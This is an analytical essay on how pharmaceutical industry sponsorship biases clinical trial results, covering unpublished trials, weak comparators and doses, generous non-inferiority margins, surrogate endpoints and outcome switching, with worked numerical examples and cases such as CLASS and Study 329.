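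Oostrom's data also support the explanation that industry chooses better drugs to test. The drugs it tested were more effective than those tested by governments and academics. But industry also tested a given drug against comparison drugs whose average efficacy was 0.13 standard deviations lower. A count of favourable results therefore reflects both better drugs and weaker comparison drugs, as well as the separate effect of sponsorship.

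### Missing trials and trial design

Publication bias seems to cause much of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. For sponsored arms, each additional standard deviation of relative efficacy was associated with an increase of 15 percentage points in the chance of publication. For unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

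When Oostrom added the 77 trials to the published ones, the sponsorship effect fell by 20%. However, the results of many more trials have never become public. To estimate how many, she looked for antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. She found 163 that met her criteria, but her data contained results for only 23% of them. That implies there are roughly four trials for every one in her data.

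She then tried two assumptions about the missing trials. If each of the 77 unpublished trials represents four trials, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the data represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%. Both figures also depend on the assumptions that the registry lists every trial after 2005 and that her data include every registered trial that will ever be published.

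The range of 50% to 90% therefore reflects two guesses about what is missing, and Oostrom warns that the standard errors around each figure are large. In the 90% scenario, she counts each unpublished trial 19 times, so about three-quarters of the arms are copies from the same 77 trials. The hidden trials could have worse results than those copies if companies tended to release their less embarrassing failures, or better results if most hidden trials stopped early for administrative reasons.

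To test whether trial design explained the sponsorship effect, Oostrom predicted each drug's efficacy from the trial's size, length and dose, and from its patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. If companies chose conditions that suited their drugs, sponsored arms should have had higher predicted efficacy. Their predicted advantage was only 0.006 standard deviations, or about 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the 95% interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these features could explain almost half of the effect or could work against the sponsor.

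Oostrom's 4% is the share of her measured sponsorship effect explained by seven recorded features of trial design. It leaves out other features, such as how closely staff monitored patients or how likely those patients were to keep taking their pills. The sponsorship effect itself also excludes some sources of bias. Oostrom always compares the same pair of drugs, so a company's choice of a weak rival cannot affect her estimate. She also takes a standard outcome from each trial, so the estimate largely misses any gain from promoting a more flattering endpoint. Publication bias may well explain most of the effect she measured, but that effect is only part of sponsor bias.

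If hidden trials are the main cause, the effect should shrink when trials become harder to hide. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals agreed to publish a trial only if researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a significant drop. The effect was close to zero among registered trials, but only 12% of the arms came from these trials, and the difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level.

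Registration may not be the cause, because a US law of 2007 required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. In the cancer trials, GSK's advantage over the Canadian group also faded, and it had disappeared by the last decade of the study. Better publication cannot explain that change, because the study counted unpublished trials throughout. The researchers suggested that GSK had fewer drugs with very large benefits left to find, or that criticism had led companies to design fairer placebo trials.

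### Effect sizes beyond psychiatry

Psychiatric trials may be unusually open to bias because a doctor has to score each patient's symptoms. Nejstgaard and colleagues looked beyond psychiatry, combining eight studies that covered 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. A meta-analysis pools trials that address much the same question, so comparing commercially funded trials with the others in the same meta-analysis reduces the risk that the difference in results comes from the drugs or diseases (*Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding*).

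The measure, a ratio of odds ratios, is the treatment's odds ratio in commercially funded trials divided by its odds ratio in the other trials. A value below 1 means commercially funded trials show larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.06), so there was no clear difference.

The researchers had planned to check whether the average ratio depended on how the eight studies sorted trials, and it did. The combined ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) for some studies, which sorted trials by funding alone, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) for others, which sorted them by the risk that the funder had influenced the trial.

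Suppose that 20% of patients on the older heart-failure pill are hospitalized or die, so the odds are 0.25. In trials free of the company's influence, the new pill has an odds ratio of 0.80. Its odds are 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, or a rate of 16.7%. With the company's influence, the odds ratio becomes 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704, the odds become 0.176 and the rate is 15.0%. The 12% reduction in the odds ratio increases the apparent benefit by about half, from 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points.

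The same distortion can make a new pill look better than an old one when the two are equally good. If the event rate is 20% with the old pill, a spurious odds ratio of 0.88 makes it 18.0% with the new one. A trial with 2,000 patients in each arm would then find the new pill significantly better about 35% of the time, compared with 2.5% in an unbiased trial. A modest change in effect size can therefore produce many more favourable results.

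The evidence for 0.88 is fairly weak. It comes from comparing different groups of studies, which may differ in other ways, and Nejstgaard and colleagues want others to confirm it. In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* gives a ratio of 1.01 for industry involvement, but only 12% of those trials lacked industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

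A much larger project, Commercial Funding in Trials (COMFIT), should give a firmer answer. Its researchers share their original datasets, which reduces the risk that only striking results are published. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues described its database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), but it came from a single study that supplied about a fifth of the data, and it was not the main analysis. The final results do not appear to be out yet. Even in the full database, 35% of trials do not report who paid for them.

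The second premise is probably true. Companies do pick better drugs, which legitimately explains some of their higher success rate, but a drug also looks better against the same comparator when its maker is involved. How much of the overall difference is bias remains uncertain. In psychiatry, at least, a good part of the bias seems to arise when sponsors decide what to publish, after a monitoring committee has finished its work.

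### Whether to mark down industry trials

Some people who write systematic reviews rate every industry-funded trial as being at high risk of bias. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt call this misguided in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024). They point out that companies can afford closer supervision of hospitals, better blinding and more thorough follow-up of patients, and that they expect regulators to inspect their work. This fits the Cochrane finding that industry trials do as well as others on the standard checks, and better on blinding.

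Their commentary accompanied a survey by Hughes and colleagues of trials in three major medical journals. The industry-funded trials had more positive results even though they were smaller, which is further evidence against the idea that companies get more positive results because they run larger trials. The industry-funded trials also used placebos and surrogate endpoints more often.

Lima and colleagues warn against taking industry results at face value, citing spin, poor comparators, endpoints that combine outcomes of very different importance, and unpublished trials. They advise looking for each of these directly and relying on a paper's methods and results instead of its discussion. Marking down a trial for its funding alone would penalise a well-run trial with a fair comparator as heavily as a bad one. It would also affect most drug trials, since industry funds 69% of them, according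 to Hróbjartsson in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*.

This advice is limited because readers can only look for problems that are visible in the published paper. At the National Academies workshop, Bero said that comparisons of published studies show that funding bias exists but do not explain how it happens. Readers can learn little from a paper about how staff ran the study or why the sponsor chose to publish it. The seven features Oostrom recorded explained almost none of the sponsorship effect, so a reader who checked them all might have found no warning other than the sponsor's name.

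But if missing trials cause most of the bias, marking down each published trial is the wrong correction, because every one could be accurate while the collection as a whole is misleading. The ratios of 1.06 for funding alone and 0.88 for likely influence also partly support Lima and colleagues, because they suggest that what the funder did matters more than whether it paid. The standard checks have no item for that kind of influence.

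*Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes how a working group of 20 experts developed the tool. A reviewer using TACIT answers questions about the trial's funders and its main academic researchers, then judges whether there is "notable concern" about conflicts of interest in the trial as a whole. The reviewer also records whether there was enough information to make that judgement.

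A reviewer can pool trials with notable concern separately from the rest, or repeat the analysis without them, rather than automatically marking them down. If the heart-failure pill cuts admissions by five percentage points in one group of trials and by three in the other, readers can see how much the result depends on the doubtful trials. This seems better than a fixed penalty, though with only a few trials in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

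The tool is usable but unfinished. Its developers held a final consensus meeting in May 2025, and Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page offers an unpublished version and lists a plan to submit a paper in early 2026. Cochrane taught reviewers how to use the tool in a February 2026 webinar, *How to address conflicts of interests in systematic reviews using TACIT*, but no journal seems to have published it. TACIT can only sort trials that a reviewer has found, so it does little about those that sponsors never published.

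## Choosing the comparator, the dose and the patients

A company can run a trial exactly as planned and still get a misleading answer, because it also chose the question. Comparator bias makes the new product look better than it would against the treatment patients would otherwise get. The comparator might be a placebo when an effective drug exists, or a rival drug at an unsuitable dose. Enrolling patients who are unlikely to do well on the rival has the same effect.

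With comparator bias, a trial can still give an accurate answer, but to the wrong question, whereas a mistake in carrying out the trial, such as failed blinding, can make the answer itself inaccurate.

Suppose half of patients respond to a new drug for schizophrenia. The company can test it against a placebo, a low dose of an older drug, or the full dose of that older drug.

| Comparator | Response to comparator | Apparent advantage of new drug | Chance of a significant win with 300 patients per arm |
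|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35% | 15 points | 96% |
| Older drug, low dose | 42% | 8 points | 50% |
| Older drug, full dose | 50% | 0 points | 2.5% |

The new drug is the same in every row, and all three trials could be honest and well run. A company that knew the approximate response rates from earlier research could choose which of the three trials to run before enrolling anyone. Oostrom's estimate leaves out this choice.

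### Doses and patients in antipsychotic trials

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another, 33 of them with drug company funding. In the abstracts of 30 of these 33, they replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and hid the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had paid for the trials then scored each abstract from 1 to 6, according to which drug it favoured.

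Both doctors judged that 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favored the sponsor's drug, including 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

The scale had no neutral score. As Heres and colleagues defined it, an abstract that called the drugs about equal but gave the sponsor's drug minor advantages scored 4, which counted as a win. The doctors also read only the abstracts, so the 90% reflects both trial design and favourable wording.

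Two of the researchers read the full reports to look at design separately. Dose was the clearest problem. Evidence from the mid-1990s put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems and brought no extra benefit, yet some later trials allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, while its competitors consistently used more.

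Other drugs may have been at a disadvantage because their doses were too low. Three trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In another three, the average dose of clozapine was below 400 mg. Some patients in those trials had treatment-resistant illness, for which other research had found doses of 600 or even 900 mg highly effective.

The speed of titration, or raising the dose, also matters. Patients have to start risperidone and clozapine at a low dose and build up, but they can take a full dose of olanzapine from the start. In a trial lasting only a few weeks, risperidone or clozapine therefore has less time to work. Raising the dose faster would solve that problem but could cause more side effects.

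The choice of patients can also favour the newer drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several of its competitors were tested against it, so some of the patients had probably tried it already. The trial reports seldom specified whether people who had not responded to it were excluded. If a fifth of the patients in the invented example had already failed to respond to the older drug, and none of them responded this time, its response rate would fall from 50% to 40%. The new drug would gain an advantage of 10 percentage points if those patients responded to it as often as the others did.

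Heres and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. The two readers knew who the sponsors were and were looking for choices that could have favored those sponsors, and nobody reran the trials with better doses to see whether the results changed. The researchers thought most of the problems were subtle and did not suspect companies of deliberately misleading readers. But a company can benefit from a bias it did not intend. Its staff know their own drug best and may take less care over the rival's dose.

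### Statins and other head-to-head trials

Unequal doses might also help explain why industry-funded statin trials so often favoured the sponsor's drug. The odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high when the test drug's maker had funded the trial (95% interval 7 to 168). Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials that compared how well different statins lowered cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint. Almost all the trials used doses that were not equivalent. A trial that compares a strong dose of one statin with a weak dose of another mostly measures the difference in dose.

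Bero and colleagues did not analyse doses in their 192 trials, so they can't say how much of the association unequal doses explain. Readers of those trials would also have struggled to find out who chose the dose, because only 20 of the 95 industry-funded papers described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor took part, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or helping to write the paper.

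Direct comparisons across medicine show a similar but smaller advantage for industry. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) randomly selected half of the trial reports published in 2011 in the medical database PubMed. They kept the 319 trials that compared active treatments and had at least 100 patients. Companies funded 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of the patients.

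About 82% of the industry-funded trials favoured the experimental treatment, compared with 63% of the others. After adjustment for trial size and design, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Larger trials were no more likely to produce a favourable result after this adjustment, so size does not explain industry's advantage here.

Competing companies rarely pay for a trial together. Flacco and colleagues found that 249 of the 319 trials compared treatments from different companies, but only three were funded by the makers of two competing drugs. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) reported a similar pattern in trials that the 15 most active companies had registered in 2006. Of the 285 that used another active treatment as the comparator, 78% had a single industry sponsor.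 A competitor would be quick to object to a poor dose of its own drug, but it usually has no part in the trial.

### How a wide margin makes success easy

Many head-to-head trials test whether a new drug is non-inferior or equivalent to the standard drug, rather than whether it is better. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is not worse than the standard drug by more than a set amount, called the margin. An equivalence trial tests whether the two drugs differ by no more than a set amount in either direction. These designs make sense when a new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take, because patients might accept a slightly lower chance of benefit in return.

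Suppose 50% of patients respond to the older drug at full dose and 47% to the new one, with 300 patients in each arm. The new drug is 3 percentage points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 points behind to 5 points ahead. The trial succeeds if the new drug is behind by less than the margin across the whole interval. It would fail with a margin of 10 points, because the new drug could be 11 points worse, but succeed with a margin of 15.

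The FDA starts from the standard drug's entire benefit over a placebo, which it calls M1 (*Through the looking glass*). In the example, M1 is 15 points, the gap between 50% and 35%. If a company used all of M1 as the margin, it could succeed with a drug barely better than a placebo, so the FDA also asks how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up, which it calls M2. Trials typically aim to preserve at least half of the standard drug's benefit, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014). Here that would mean a margin of at most 7.5 points.

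The choice greatly affects the chance of success. These figures again assume 300 patients in each arm.

| Margin | Chance of success if the new drug is equally good (50%) | Chance of success if it is 5 points worse (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 45% | 9% |
| 10 points | 69% | 23% |
| 15 points | 96% | 69% |

An honest company also has a reason to prefer a wide margin. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so a strict margin can make the trial very expensive.

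Heres and colleagues objected to two antipsychotic trials in which a drug needed just over 60% of its rival's effect to be accepted, measured as the fall in a symptom score. That fall includes any improvement patients would have had on a placebo. In the invented example, 60% of the older drug's response rate is 30%, which is lower than the rate on placebo.

The margins used in real trials are often generous. Gladstone and Vach collected 174 non-inferiority trials from trial registers and four major journals. In the trials that counted successes and failures, the standard treatment worked in 82% of patients on average, and the median margin was 10 percentage points. With those figures, a new treatment could fail in 28% of patients instead of 18% and still be within the margin.

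Gladstone and Vach then simulated how often a treatment that passed such a trial would actually be worse than the standard one. If 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse, the median probability that a successful one was worse was 56%. If only half were worse, about 36% of the successful ones would be. They acknowledge that the second assumption may be closer to the truth, because other research has found that the average difference between new and standard treatments in these trials is near zero.

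Losses can also build up over time, which researchers call biocreep. If each new drug has a response rate 5 percentage points lower than the last and then becomes the comparator for the next, response rates fall from 50% to 45%, 40% and 35%. After three generations, doctors would be prescribing a drug no better than a placebo, although every trial had succeeded.

A margin set in percentage points becomes more generous if patients on the standard drug have fewer events than expected. Suppose a company expects 20% of heart patients on the standard drug to be hospitalised or die, and sets a margin of 4 points, which allows the new drug's rate to be 1.2 times as high (24% against 20%). If only 10% have these events, the same 4 points allows a rate 1.4 times as high. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* reports that recalculating the margins from the actual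 event rates changed the outcome in one of every four trials.

Companies nearly always succeed with these designs. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, 55 of 57 industry-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials (96%) had the desired result. *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* (Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues, 2016) points out that only 20 of the 28 trials without industry funding (71%) had the desired result. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

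But their own data do not show the same gap. Of 175 non-inferiority comparisons published between 1993 and 2009, 83% succeeded, with no important difference by type of funder. Gladstone and Vach also found no sign that companies used wider margins, since the median probability that a successful treatment was really worse was 56% whether or not a drug company sponsored the trial.

So there is little evidence that industry sets its margins more generously than other funders do. Companies choose the design somewhat more often, in 31% of industry trials in the 2011 sample compared with 24% of trials with only non-profit funding. The design makes a favourable result likely whoever uses it, so part of the industry's advantage may come simply from using it more.

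### Placebo or a working drug

Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, examined 1,533 trials published from 2015 to 2019. The comparator was a placebo in 45.5% of industry-funded trials and 23.5% of the others.

In the same data, industry trials used an active comparator slightly more often than other trials (45.3% against 43.2%), which gives little support to the idea that companies use placebos to avoid testing their products against working treatments. The other trials more often used comparators that were neither a placebo nor an active treatment. Only 50% of them tested drugs, compared with 81% of industry trials, and a placebo is often impractical for surgery or a change in how a hospital organises care.

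*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* makes a narrower and more useful comparison, covering only biologics, which are drugs that come from living organisms. In its results table, 79 of 116 industry-funded trials (68%) used a placebo or no comparator, compared with 17 of 35 other trials (49%). The abstract gives the industry figure as 78%, but the reported significance test matches 68%. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, and it may partly arise because companies and public funders test drugs at different stages.

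A company has some good reasons to use a placebo. It makes the drug, so it can easily make a matching dummy pill, which allows proper blinding. Hughes and colleagues note that it also has little incentive to use an available medicine instead, even when that comparison would be more useful to doctors.

Regulators often want a placebo arm too. If a trial finds no difference between two drugs, both may have worked or neither may have, for instance because the patients were too mildly ill to benefit from any drug. If it does find a difference, it can be hard to tell whether one drug helped or the other did harm, as happened in the VIGOR trial, which compared the painkiller Vioxx with naproxen. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* (Wangge, Putzeist and colleagues, 2013) gives a disguised example from Europe, in which a company proposed a two-arm non-inferiority trial and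 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) strongly recommended adding a placebo arm.

The best design is often a three-arm trial that compares the new drug with a placebo and with the standard drug at its proper dose. In the invented example, the response rates would be 50% for the new drug, 35% for the placebo and 50% for the standard drug, which would show that the new drug works but offers no advantage over the old one. A trial with only a placebo is a fair way to answer the regulator's question, but it becomes misleading when the company or a doctor treats the result as a reason to prefer the new drug to existing ones.

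This defence is weaker when patients are seriously ill and effective treatment exists. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* criticises several trials in advanced prostate cancer on these grounds. In one of them, AFFIRM, patients whose cancer had worsened after chemotherapy received either enzalutamide or a placebo, although modestly effective alternatives were available. At least 61% of the placebo group received another treatment after their disease progressed. Giving them that treatment from the start would probably have reduced enzalutamide's apparent survival benefit.

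### What a monitoring committee would see

An independent committee monitoring the trial of the new schizophrenia drug against the underdosed rival might see nothing wrong in its report. Halfway through, 50% of patients might be responding in one arm and 42% in the other, with accurate data and intact blinding. The low dose of the rival may even be causing few side effects. If the gap were wide enough to cross the stopping threshold, the committee could correctly follow its charter and recommend ending the trial early because the new drug was ahead, which would give the company its misleading result sooner.

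A committee can notice too high a dose more easily, because it may cause visible harm. The committee might have questioned a trial giving 12 mg of risperidone if the side effects had been severe. But stiffness and tremor are known effects of antipsychotics, and the members might well consider them acceptable.

A psychiatrist who recognised the bad dose before enrolment could refuse to serve on the monitoring committee. That would put some pressure on the company, which would not want to explain the refusal, but it could appoint someone less demanding. The firewall that keeps interim results from the company doesn't help, because the company already knows from earlier trials that a weak dose will perform poorly.

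### Who can change the design

Regulators have the most influence, because a company needs their approval to sell its drug. In Europe a company can ask the EMA for advice before a trial begins. Wangge and colleagues read 156 confidential letters of advice on non-inferiority trials from 2008 and 2009. Of the 86 answers that discussed the margin, 42 accepted the company's proposal, 9 questioned its justification and 35 recommended a stricter margin.

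However, a company does not have to ask for advice or follow it, though ignoring it presumably makes approval less likely. Regulators also don't always agree. For diabetes drugs, a 2008 FDA draft suggested a margin of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, while the EMA's 2011 guideline suggested 0.3. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a trial using 0.3 needs about 78% more patients than one using 0.4.

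Ethics committees, which must approve a trial before it starts, could refuse to let patients receive an inferior treatment. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, says researchers should test a new treatment against the best proven one. In practice, committees approve many trials with poor comparators. In *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the control treatments in 453 late-stage cancer drug trials with the clinical guidelines in force at the time. Ethics committees in China had approved these trials between 2016 and 2021.

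In 60 of the trials (13%), the control treatment was not the best available, and in 35 of those, no earlier guideline recommended it for that use. The 60 trials involved 18,610 patients. The problem also occurs outside China. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found suboptimal controls in the trials behind 16 of 97 FDA cancer drug approvals (about 17%) and in 43 of 387 cancer trials in major journals (11%).

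The effect of these comparators on the results is less clear. Only 105 of the Chinese trials had published findings. All 12 with a suboptimal control were positive, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%), but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance. China's drug regulator issued guidance in November 2021 asking companies to compare cancer drugs with the best current treatment, too late to affect most of the trials in the study.

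Health technology assessors advise health systems on whether a new drug is worth its price. They need to know what the drug adds to existing treatment, but a placebo trial leaves out that comparison. They can reject a weak comparison or recommend a lower price, and some advise companies before a trial begins. But they usually receive the evidence after the trial, when it is too late to change the comparator.

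Heres and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for head-to-head trials, which is to ask the rival drug's manufacturer to propose its dose and titration schedule. Alternatively, the sponsor could consult outside experts and name them in the paper. Either would add little to the cost of a trial, but a competitor might also try to bias the trial in its own favor, and sponsors are not obliged to ask.

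Public funders can avoid the conflict of interest by running comparisons themselves, as the US National Institute of Mental Health did for antipsychotics with a large trial called CATIE. Flacco and colleagues want non-profit organisations to control more large trials, but in their 2011 sample, trials funded only by non-profits included just 15% of the patients. Heres and colleagues doubt that public money could ever cover all the comparisons doctors need, and they warn that independent researchers can also choose poor doses or unsuitable patients.

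## Choosing the endpoint and changing it later

The heart-failure company planned to judge its pill by hospital admissions or deaths over two years. Before enrolling anyone, it could have chosen an easier endpoint, such as the level of a blood marker after three months. Or it could have run the two-year trial, found no difference in admissions or deaths, and then published the blood marker as the main result.

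The results firewall has no bearing on the early choice, and it hinders the later change only while the company is still blinded.

### Endpoints that are easier to win

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Companies have a good reason to use surrogates, which can make trials smaller and shorter. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in admissions or deaths from 20% to 17%, the heart-failure company would need about 3,500 patients in each arm. If 40% of patients on the old pill and 55% on the new one reached a target level of the blood marker, about 230 per arm would be enough, and the trial could finish in months.

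A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint without helping the patient. Grey, Grey and Bolland (2018), in *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals*, point out that lowering HbA1c does not always reduce the complications of diabetes. They also cite research on cancer drugs that the FDA approved on surrogate endpoints between 2008 and 2012. Later trials tested 23 of these drugs against endpoints that matter to patients, and only five prolonged survival.

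Some fields rely almost entirely on surrogate endpoints. In the statin study, Bero and colleagues found that 189 of the 192 trials reported only surrogates, so doctors can learn little about heart attacks from the strong link there between sponsor and result.

A composite endpoint, such as the heart-failure company's "admission or death", counts a patient who has any one of several events. Suppose 5% of patients die in each arm, and the share who are admitted but survive is 15% in the control arm and 12% in the pill arm. The composite is then 20% against 17%, and the company can truthfully announce that its pill reduces "admission or death", though it prevents no deaths. Composites also have a legitimate use, since counting more events lets a trial enrol fewer patients.

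The length of follow-up matters too. A three-month trial can miss a benefit that fades or a harm that takes a year to appear.

### Whether industry's advantage comes from surrogates

*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) analysed 509 two-arm trials published in *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* between 2013 and September 2015. The pooled odds ratio for a good outcome with the new treatment was 1.92 (95% interval 1.72 to 2.14) in trials funded only by companies and 1.32 (1.26 to 1.39) in trials funded only by non-profit sources.

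The gap came from drug trials, where the type of endpoint made a large difference. Among trials of devices, procedures and other treatments, the odds ratios did not clearly differ (1.44 and 1.38).

| Endpoint in drug trials | Company funding only: odds ratio (95% interval) | Non-profit funding only: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, such as death or stroke | 1.55 (1.43–1.67), 86 trials | 1.29 (1.18–1.43), 82 trials |
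| Surrogate, such as a blood test or scan | 4.10 (2.64–6.37), 31 trials | 1.66 (1.11–2.47), 11 trials |

If 30% of control patients reach the target, an odds ratio of 4.10 means that about 64% of patients on the new drug reach it. With an odds ratio of 1.66, about 42% do.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado conclude that industry's advantage is mainly associated with surrogate endpoints in drug trials. They also report no difference between funders on clinical endpoints, but their published numbers suggest there is one. The two intervals in the table's first row only just touch, and a standard test on those numbers gives *p* of about 0.004. Industry's advantage seems to be largest on surrogate endpoints but not limited to them.

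The large odds ratio is also hard to interpret because the trials tested different drugs for different diseases. A drug that clears a virus from the blood of most patients would produce a very large odds ratio on a surrogate endpoint even in an unbiased trial. A company that knows from early trials which measurement its drug improves will naturally choose that measurement, and the result will be accurate, but only for that measurement.

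Across all 509 trials, company-funded trials did not clearly use surrogate endpoints more often than non-profit trials (26% against 20%). Among drug trials alone, the difference was larger, about 26% against 12%, and is probably not due to chance. Hughes and colleagues also found surrogates more often in industry trials.

Grey and colleagues did not find that industry-funded trials used surrogate endpoints more often. They examined 360 trials from 2013 and 2014 in 17 leading general and specialist journals. The main endpoint was purely a surrogate in 57% of trials with any industry funding and 66% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Treatments showed a benefit at similar rates, 44% in the industry-funded trials and 41% in the rest.

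The two studies defined surrogate endpoints very differently. Grey and colleagues classed 62% of main endpoints as surrogates, while Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado classed only 22% as surrogates. The latter study, which was larger, looked only at yes-or-no outcomes, which excludes most measurements such as average blood pressure, and it counted survival without the cancer getting worse as a clinical endpoint. Grey and colleagues did not compare drug trials separately. In their non-industry trials, 41% of the treatments were things like health education or new ways of organising care, so a difference confined to drugs would be hard to see.

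So companies probably don't choose surrogates much more often than other researchers do. But they may gain more from using surrogates, because they know which one suits their drug.

In the same 360 trials, composites were the main endpoint in 14% of industry trials and 13% of the others, so there is no sign of a difference. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which trials had composites and which had several separate main endpoints, but the proportion of each differs little by funder.

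### Ten chances to win

A company that waits for the results before choosing its endpoint has a much bigger advantage. Suppose the two pills are equally good and the company tests each endpoint at the usual 5% level. With ten independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance of at least one in the company's favour is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single endpoint.

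Endpoints in a real trial are seldom independent, because a patient who stays out of hospital can probably also walk further and breathe more easily. Correlated results rise and fall together, so the sponsor has fewer separate chances of a favorable result than it would with independent endpoints.

| Correlation between each pair of ten test results | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
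| 0 (independent) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 (in effect a single endpoint) | 5% |

The usual remedy is to name one main endpoint in advance, but a trial can instead divide the 5% false-positive rate among its endpoints. If ten independent endpoints are each tested at the 0.5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. Neither remedy works if the company can change its main endpoint once it knows the results.

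### CLASS and Study 329

The CLASS trial tested whether the arthritis drug celecoxib caused fewer serious stomach and upper gut problems than two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac. *Haemoglobin decreases in NSAID users over time* reports that the investigators randomly assigned half of the 7,968 patients to celecoxib and that treatment lasted up to 15 months.

The published paper concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers over six months. Its authors already had the 12-month results, which showed no advantage for celecoxib, but did not disclose them, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Researchers can have good reasons to prefer an earlier date, for instance if many patients later stop taking their pills, but readers who see only the six-month figures can't judge those reasons.

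In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, compared the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo and an older drug in 275 depressed adolescents. The protocol listed two main endpoints and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of them. The 2001 paper still called the drug effective because it had done better on four other measures. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, counted at least 27 outcomes in all. Four significant results out of 27 is more than chance would usually produce if the endpoints were independent, but depression scores from the same patients tend to agree, so a single chance difference between the groups can produce all four.

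In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial from the company's records. Using the protocol's endpoints, they found that neither drug worked better than the placebo, and that paroxetine increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

A stronger monitoring committee would not have corrected either paper, because both involved choosing which finished results to show doctors. The CLASS researchers had a full year of data when they published half of it.

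### Comparing protocols with papers

To learn how common such changes are, researchers need to know what each trial originally planned. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, obtained the protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 resulting papers, covering 3,736 outcomes.

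Of the 82 trials that named a main endpoint in either the protocol or the papers, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. In 20 trials, a planned main endpoint was missing from the papers altogether, and in 11, the papers had a main endpoint that did not appear in the protocol. None of the papers disclosed the change.

Papers were also more likely to give complete figures for significant results. For measures of benefit, the odds of complete reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for others. That would be the ratio if, for example, papers fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high, but that figure comes from only 18 trials.

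Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had omitted any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had. Asking trial authors about missing outcomes is evidently not a reliable check.

However, the discrepancies favoured significant results in only 16 of the 51 trials. They favoured non-significant results in 14 and were mixed or unclear in the rest. Some researchers had probably written a vague protocol and never looked at it again.

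In the Cochrane methodology review *Comparison of protocols and registry entries to published reports*, Dwan, Altman and colleagues gathered 16 studies and found that, across them, the share of trial reports that had changed, added or dropped a main endpoint ranged from 4% to 50%. Chan and colleagues' 62% is above this range, presumably because the reviewers counted the same 51 trials as a share of all 102.

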